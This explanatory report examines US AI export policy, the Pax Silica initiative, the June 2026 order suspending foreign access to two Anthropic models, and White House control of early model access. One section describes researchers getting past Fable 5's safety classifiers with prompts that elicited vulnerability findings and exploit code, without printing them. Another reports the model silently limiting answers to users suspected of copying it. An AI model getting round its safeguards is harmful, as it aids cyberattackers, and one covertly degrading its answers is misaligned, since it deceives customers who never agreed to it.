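The money is modest so far, and most members have yet to see a practical benefit. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and in August it invited bids for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million for a single award. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of the $250 million the government had spent, or whether anyone had won the Panama contract.

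### Recipients that changed policy

G42 is the clearest case of a recipient that reduced its ties to China to obtain American technology, and it did so before Trump returned to office. The company had used Huawei equipment and owned stakes in Chinese firms, and American officials suspected that technology could pass through it to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. It sold its Chinese holdings, including a stake in ByteDance. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances.

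The UAE had earlier refused a similar exchange. It suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighters in December 2021, after Washington pressed it to remove Huawei from its mobile networks, among other conditions. The comparison suggests that AI chips were a better inducement than fighters, but Washington also asked less of G42. One company's servers are easier to replace than a national phone network, and G42 needed American chips for the business it wanted to be in. G42 also faced a threat, because BIS had tightened its licensing rules for the Gulf two months before Peng's announcement.

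Saudi Arabia has made a similar offer. In May 2024 the head of Alat, a state-backed electronics company, said the company would give up its Chinese investments if Washington asked. This stated willingness is weaker evidence than the actual removal of equipment.

In July 2025, while Washington was considering new limits on chip sales to Malaysia, the country changed its law to require permits for anyone re-exporting American AI chips. BIS still named Malaysia in November 2026 as one of five countries with a high risk of diversion. Other governments may conclude that half-measures gain them little, or that Washington does not reliably reward concessions.

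The Philippines joined Pax Silica in April 2026 and planned an industrial zone north of Manila with the United States. In May the head of the Philippine agency that owns the land said that the Americans had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for their staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. The two governments kept the zone in their plans. A host can evidently reject terms it dislikes without losing the offer, at least when Washington also wants the project.

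### Does spreading technology create more lasting influence?

*Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison 2026), an American Enterprise Institute article, argues for spreading American AI. Jamison argues that more users give a developer more data and feedback, which improve its models, while other companies build software and skills around them. Countries that come to rely on American technology adopt its standards and buy more of it. Refusing to sell sends customers to competitors, who tend to remain in business after the restriction ends. Jamison would still restrict military uses and hostile governments. In Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*, Helberg goes further, arguing that winning the AI race takes both innovation and diffusion and defending some Nvidia sales to China itself.

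Jamison's historical examples of American operating systems, cloud computing, financial services and entertainment are good evidence that openness brings customers and profits, but he names no government that gave up a policy because it used American software. G42 did change its conduct, in response to a condition Washington had placed on a scarce good. Unconditional sales may create goodwill and shared standards over many years, but they are less useful for obtaining a particular concession.

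Spreading technology and withholding it are also less opposed than they appear in the debate. Hirschman's influence effect comes from the power to stop a trade, which requires that the other country first depend on it. In the cost formula from the first section, with σ = 2, raising the American share of a country's AI spending from 80 to 90 per cent doubles the cost of a complete cut-off. This gives Washington a reason to seek that additional share, and a cautious buyer a reason to give it to another supplier.

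How long the dependence lasts will vary by product. A health ministry that has bought a full package, with its data, security and applications arranged around one supplier, would need far longer to switch than a company that only uses a chatbot. Chips create a recurring dependence because buyers want new ones every few years and must apply for another licence each time.

#### Recipients with leverage of their own

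Once OpenAI has a gigawatt of computing in Abu Dhabi, it will depend on land, electricity and local law that the UAE controls. Gulf funds also own shares in leading American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. If Washington wanted to punish the UAE for some policy, it would have to consider the harm to American companies, and Emirati officials know it. The United States still has more leverage, since the UAE has no other source of comparable chips. But the UAE's leverage will grow as more American computing moves to the Gulf, and it would grow fastest if American companies ran short of electricity at home.

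Poorer or less united partners have less to bargain with. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the lack of a common semiconductor policy weakens Europe's bargaining position, even though ASML is Dutch. Europe is nevertheless trying to reduce its dependence. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a contribution to its own "tech sovereignty". The EU signed shortly after the Commission adopted a package of measures to strengthen European supply. Joining Pax Silica, the American group, has not made Singapore or Kazakhstan choose a side, as both have also joined the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

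#### Leakage to China

US chips sold to partners can also end up serving China, through smuggling or rental. After this happened in South-East Asia, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced new licence requirements for Singapore and four other countries. Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and had signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before the rule took effect. Its promises on technology security evidently did not remove Washington's doubts about where chips sold there would go.

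The Gulf deals have stricter terms than ordinary sales, and a few huge data centres are easier to inspect than hundreds of small buyers. Renting out computing power is harder to control, because the operator must find out who really owns each customer. The risk also matters more in the Gulf than Helberg's defence of sales to China might suggest, because the GB300s going there belong to the Blackwell generation, which the US government still doesn't allow companies to sell to Chinese buyers.

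#### Offers that Washington can withdraw

A buyer has to pay for integration before it gets most of the benefit, so even a fairly small risk of revocation can remove much of an offer's value. Suppose that connecting a government's systems to an American model costs as much as three years of benefits, and that the system will be useful for five. With secure access, the net gain is two years' worth of benefits. With a one in ten chance each year of losing access permanently, the expected benefit falls to about 3.7 years' worth and the net gain to about 0.7, a reduction of about two thirds.

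Washington has given buyers reason to err on the high side when estimating that risk. The Gulf states faced a licence requirement in 2023, a quota system in January 2025 and negotiated deals from May 2025. In June 2026 the American government cut all foreigners off from two Anthropic models, with no exception for members of Pax Silica. Ten more countries joined the initiative that month, so the cut-off did not deter governments from signing, but the declaration is non-binding and commits them to little. Rebuilding a tax office or a hospital network around American models would be better evidence of their confidence.

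Partners are less exposed to being cut off when they receive chips than when they rely on hosted models. G42, for example, can keep using the GB300s it has received even if Washington refuses the next licence. This makes chips the more attractive offer, but it gives Washington less power over a recipient after delivery.

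## The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening, Americans included, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. The order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Although the episode was short, it is the best evidence so far of how withholding a hosted model works.

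### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Trump administration. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) traces the dispute to a Pentagon contract from which the company wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the label in court.

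Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, got Mythos 5. A person close to the company said that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

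Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and other senior officials about it (International Business Times UK, *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*). The officials decided to cut off access, and Trump approved the decision soon afterwards (Washington Examiner, *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*).

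Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's is-informed letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 on Friday afternoon, and the company reportedly had about ninety minutes to comply. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding and complains that Lutnick gave no details of the security concern.

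Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after that. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick lifted them on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

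| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved American organisations |

The withdrawal did not open Mythos 5 to foreign organisations. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still negotiating with the government over access for its other partners, including some abroad.

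### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

In American export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Lutnick's letter covered foreign persons wherever they were. A French student in Boston is a foreign person, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, and neither an email address nor a payment card proves citizenship.

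Greenberg Traurig points out that customers build Anthropic's models into coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents. Many prompts come through these products rather than Anthropic's own site, so a request from an American company's account may come from an engineer in Bangalore.

Mistakes would have had serious consequences, since Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". If 100 million foreigners had tried to use Fable 5, a nationality check that caught 99.99 per cent of them would still have let 10,000 through.

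The order also covered Anthropic's employees, and CFR president Michael Froman notes that some of the people who created and maintain these models are foreign nationals. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

So the company's explanation is believable. But in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) writes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably because it made American customers share the loss. The exemption of 26 June avoided the nationality problem by listing organisations and admitting all their staff, including foreigners. A list is practical for companies that run critical infrastructure, but not for a product used by the general public.

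### What the government feared and what Anthropic answered

Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a margin for error. The Amazon researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws anyway. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

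Officials feared that others could use the same gap to access the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic says that model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable 5.

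Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration code, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, was not alarmed either. After reading the report, which Anthropic had shared, she told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had worked with known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and had found no new ones in real software.

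Still, someone might have developed the technique further, and officials may have had evidence they kept secret. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. However, the government disclosed no specific threat. By the end of June, nobody had reported a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour at once.

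Froman mentions another explanation, a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Many people suspected that the government held a grudge, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, encouraged them by declaring that "every passing day" vindicated the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. But the government lifted the order within three weeks without making Anthropic give in over autonomous weapons or surveillance, and the concessions it announced were all about security.

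Before the order ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers meant the old safeguards too, as Anthropic's wording implies, the department's own testers rated highly the same protection that its secretary had treated as inadequate.

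### Emerging technologies and military intelligence

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines in turn.

A clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The Act also sets out a process for identifying such technologies, which includes consultation between agencies and notice to the public. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to ask whether he had followed this process. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) reproduces their letter.

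The other, a regulation on military intelligence, allows BIS to require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that goods or technology will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to restrict Canadians and Britons as well. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the fear some factual basis, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Earlier is-informed letters were much narrower. The department regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The government could argue that a foreign intelligence officer can open an account from any country under a false name, and that Anthropic had no way to tell.

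The department can rely on either provision only if export law covers AI models. The Act defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of some other item. Rozenshtein thinks a model's weights fit this definition best, but Lutnick named the models themselves and did not identify any item for which they were necessary. The regulations do include the word "models" in their definition of technology, but it has been there since at least 1996, when nobody had this kind of model in mind.

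### Is using a model an export?

Even if a model is controlled technology, the department had to show that a user in Toronto, or a foreign user in Chicago, receives it.

Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export." If an American engineer shows controlled designs to an Indian colleague in California, the law treats this as an export to India. If the colleague has since become a permanent resident of Canada, it counts as an export to Canada, and if she holds an American green card, it is not an export. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal anything.

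The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers read, but not object code, which computers run, even though a skilled person can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from the object code. Harvard Law Review argues that if this possibility does not make object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make an answer from Fable 5 one either. The comparison is persuasive on the wording of the rules but weaker on the danger, since distillation already works well enough that American developers spend heavily on preventing it.

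The main obstacle to applying the order to foreigners abroad is the Commerce Department's own advice, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that cloud computing is not an export. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

Congress appeared to read the law the same way. On 12 January the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS license remote access and punish violations, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, explains that the 2018 law does not explicitly address remote access. The bill was still before the Senate during the shutdown. On 25 June, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged its passage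 to close what the group called a dangerous loophole.

A government lawyer could answer that legislators sometimes confirm a power an agency already has. But the bill would settle only part of the dispute, because it concerns remote access to items that the export regulations already cover. The department would still have to show that a model is one of those items.

Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a single answer from a model might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build, for example, a cyberattack tool. This avoids the problem of release because answers undoubtedly reach users. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers. Sanctions law is another possible basis, because American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. The Harvard Law Review considers it even weaker, since Congress has barred the use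 of the emergency powers behind those sanctions against "informational materials".

The department has not clearly built on the theory behind its June order, which treated remote use as an export. Its November rule on rented chips regulates the chips themselves, perhaps because officials doubted that a court would accept a general rule based on that theory.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The company asked the judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that the company had a contractual right to Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also called the model "integral to building and operating its platform", which seems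 exaggerated because Fable 5 had been available for only three days.

Legion dropped the case once access returned, so no court ruled on it. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes the company's lawyer, who said the case was about whether an agency could act "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the order and that the law did not require one. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to approve is-informed letters. His answer, as S&P Global (2026) reports it, did not address the separate process in the 2018 Act that the four members had asked about. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made policy through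 private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before it paid for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### Pressure on a company, not on a state

Washington made no demand of any foreign government, so the order was protective denial. It probably kept little capability from hostile users. If Anthropic's tests are right, users could already get everything the reported technique gave them from other models, one of them Chinese. Mythos 5 was already limited to chosen partners. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. The order would have been much more useful if someone had found a serious bypass and was about to share it.

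The order's effect on Anthropic is easier to see. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government testers expanded early access and provided computing power for joint research. Some of this continued almost two years of work with the government, so Anthropic conceded less than the list suggests.

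The government could still reimpose the requirement. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to do so "should circumstances change", and points out that he set no criteria and offered no appeal. The law firm had represented Legion, but the quoted words support its reading. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had by then restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The clearest new leverage Washington gained from the order was therefore over American developers.

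### Who paid for it

Most users lost little, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and users could switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening. Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), twice the price of Opus, so the customers who chose it presumably found it clearly better for some tasks. But it had been out for only three days, which is too short for many businesses to rebuild their work around a model. The same order a year after the launch would have been far more disruptive.

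Cyber defenders had more to lose. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, Matthew Ferren, a former Pentagon cyber strategist, describes the plan that the order interrupted, in which American companies and agencies would use the best models to fix as many software flaws as possible before adversaries had similarly capable models. He cites estimates that China's leading models were three to eight months behind. If that lead is the time available for repairs, 18 days without Fable 5 used up between 7 and 20 per cent of it. The organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June lost 14 days.

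No good measure of the total cost exists. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) comes closest, but it covers only Anthropic and gives one forecaster's estimates rather than recorded losses. On 18 June, with both models still off, its central forecast of the company's annualised revenue for May 2027 was $93 billion, the same as before the order. The estimated chance that Anthropic would go public before late May 2027 fell from about 88 to 78 per cent. The low end of the range for the company's later market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion after Lutnick lifted the order. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, four weeks earlier than the central forecast.

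Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could lead to lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies have to disclose such risks in a prospectus, so the warning does not show how large Anthropic thought they were.

### Arguments over the order

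In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless (2026) defends the government's speed. Loveless argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that officials who fear a dangerous release should stop it first and judge the technical merits later. This is reasonable, because the government can restore a service within days but cannot take back an attack tool that has spread. But the argument supports a short pause better than one of 18 days, especially if Anthropic could show early on that weaker models did the same things.

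Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should have the power to block unacceptably dangerous models, but only after an outside assessment and with protection against political favouritism.

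The Atlantic Council accepts that a restriction might have been justified and objects mainly to the method. Export controls normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, whereas this order cut a whole class of people off from an entire service. The Council wants public criteria for restricting a model, and it wants BIS to act only on a written finding from CAISI. Under its proposal, Congress would see the evidence for an emergency order within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. The 30-day limit would not have shortened the 18-day shutdown, but written evidence might have, because Anthropic could have answered it openly.

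R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* claims more broadly that export controls can only work where there are physical chokepoints. The June order suggests otherwise for hosted models, since a single letter ended all use of Fable 5 within hours. The government had trouble limiting the cutoff to the people it wanted to exclude.

Dean Ball, who briefly worked in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" because the same government wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping its best models from Britain. Ferren worries about the effect on allies, whom Washington is asking to build on American AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly cited the order to other G7 leaders as a warning against relying on American AI. Ferren also blames Anthropic, which apologised on 11 June after it emerged that Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected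 of trying to copy it. This resembled the degraded GPS signal, though on a smaller scale and by a private company, and customers had not agreed to it. Anthropic can reassure customers about hidden limits by disclosing them, but it cannot promise that Washington won't issue another order.

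## How the US government came to decide who gets new models first

In April 2026 Anthropic alone chose which organisations could use its strongest model. By July, White House officials were reportedly making such choices, though Congress had passed no law giving them this role. They acquired it through a voluntary scheme, private requests and the example of what had happened to Anthropic. In September they used it to keep a new model from Britain when American organisations already had it.

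### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

AI companies have released models in stages since at least 2019, when OpenAI published its early language model GPT-2 in several versions and shared it with selected partners first. OpenAI was worried about disinformation then, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, but by 2026 the main worry was hacking.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, but did not release it to the public. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable one. The launch partners were mostly large American companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase, along with the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source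 software. About 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. People in other countries benefited indirectly, because when Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, users everywhere receive the repair.

Few foreign bodies could use the model themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, evaluated it in April. Anthropic widened access on 2 June, which RUSI believes was partly to make amends with European organisations. Ten days later, the export order stopped all foreign use of the new Mythos 5.

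OpenAI set up a similar group, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. Both companies often gave early access to major business customers, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. Early access was therefore partly a commercial favour before the government took an interest.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. He privately signed a weaker version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

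Section 1 sets out the general policy. Section 2 is about defending American computer systems. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". It also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws.

Section 3 covers early access. Under clause (a), officials develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". The threshold is based only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking would not be covered.

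Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive the model, and work with the government to choose those partners. For example, if a developer planned to give its partners a model on 1 October, officials could have it from 1 September, and the public might wait until November or later. RUSI calls this a "preview before the preview". The clause neither requires trusted partners to be American nor mentions allies.

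Clause (c) states that "nothing in this section" authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the June export order a stark contradiction of this promise. The order did go against the spirit of the promise, but the clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers, including the export-control powers that Lutnick used ten days later.

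Section 4 of the order directs prosecutors to prioritise hacking that involves AI. Section 5 prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, so an organisation left off a partner list could not appeal under it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order provides no new money and that the framework could miss dangerous models if a major developer refused to take part. The leading developers did take part, probably because of what happened to Anthropic that month.

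### GPT-5.6 and the July reports

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but that day it introduced the model only for a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told users that the limited launch was "at the request of the US government". On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

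By then, officials were negotiating more general standards with the developers. The talks were meant to settle benchmarks, timelines and who could have access, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026).

CNBC reported on 17 July that the administration was dictating which companies and other organisations could use the latest models, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, which it did through a programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases by private companies.

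Both accounts could be accurate. Officials can let OpenAI set the public launch date and still choose who uses the model before then, which is close to what clause (b) of the order describes. The denial is harder to reconcile with the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI was legally free to ignore the request, but it changed its launch plan on the day it received public attention. It then waited 12 days for approval, so a customer in Berlin or São Paulo faced the same delay as if the law had required it.

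### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The administration launched the clearinghouse in the same week as the CNBC report, about two weeks after the order's deadline. The Treasury leads it, with the NSA and CISA, and companies take part voluntarily. If twenty organisations use similar models to scan the same open-source program, they may all find the same flaw and send its volunteer maintainers twenty reports, while nobody examines a less popular program. To prevent this, the clearinghouse divides up the scanning. It also checks that the flaws are real and decides which repairs are most urgent.

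A list of unrepaired software flaws can show attackers how to break in, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting such data in federal systems makes those systems a target. Foreign governments have a further concern: the NSA, which spies on foreign computer networks as well as protecting American ones, may learn of a flaw in software they use before they do. The order has no rule on when officials must tell foreign users. Still, foreigners would be worse off if nobody found the flaws or if attackers found them first.

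### A framework that only participants could read

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and went through it with companies at staff-level meetings on 4 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework.

People briefed on the meetings described parts of the framework to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have "state-of-the-art capabilities" and pose "national security risks". The framework does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies jointly review the models. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, few employees may use them, and logs record who does.

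The framework does not apply to open-weight models and explicitly leaves them unrestricted after release, so it cannot delay the Chinese models that compete most directly with American ones abroad. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the leading models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Another source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says that American companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces", an incentive Chinese companies do not have.

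Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favors the big companies that have read the framework, because a smaller developer cannot prepare for a test it has not seen.

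The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Adam Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), on the legal site Lawfare. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces present one person's argument, though he says experts from across the political spectrum share it. "Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, but it describes the whole system less accurately, since a licensing system normally has an application procedure, known criteria and a formal decision.

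### Can American companies share new models with allied governments?

It is not publicly known whether the framework restricts sharing with foreign governments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Conner listed the question as open two months later. The best evidence is how the administration treated Britain.

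In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. A senior official told Politico the request was justified "because they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. The official added that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing models with partners.

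That explanation is consistent with the June order, which lets the US government see a model before anyone else. But *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations", so American companies were using it while testers from the British government, a US ally, could not. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to reach more partners, including foreign ones.

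The administration withdrew the request within about three weeks, the *Telegraph* reported on 11 October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented. If the report is right, American developers may again give the British institute models before release. The report is not evidence that France, Japan or the EU can expect the same access, and Britain has only informal permission, which Washington could easily withdraw.

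### New bodies in the autumn

At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump has called it "morally binding".

The Super Intelligence Force, a new task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is to turn the accord into policy. It adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members discussed no new laws or rules there but commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. Clayton may also let the industry set up its own standards body, according to *CFR outlines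 priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

The task force has moved decisions closer to the White House and the intelligence agencies. Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which the June order had given a large role, has no place on the task force. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which had judged Fable 5's safeguards during the June dispute, now has a new name and less independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. This would bring political advisers closer to the technical finding that should be the basis for any decision to withhold a model.

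### How Washington puts pressure on developers

The administration can make a voluntary request persuasive because it has several ways to reward or punish a company, and it has already used the harshest of them on Anthropic.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused terms that would allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Congress wrote the law behind that designation mainly to counter foreign sabotage and spying. The designation keeps a company out of Pentagon contracts and discourages other contractors from using its products. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems at the end of February, a day after the government moved against Anthropic.

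Anthropic sued in two courts, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. In late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation made under a different law. The dispute was still in the courts in the summer, according to *License to model* (2026), a July briefing from the law firm HSF Kramer, and the Center for American Progress, writing in August.

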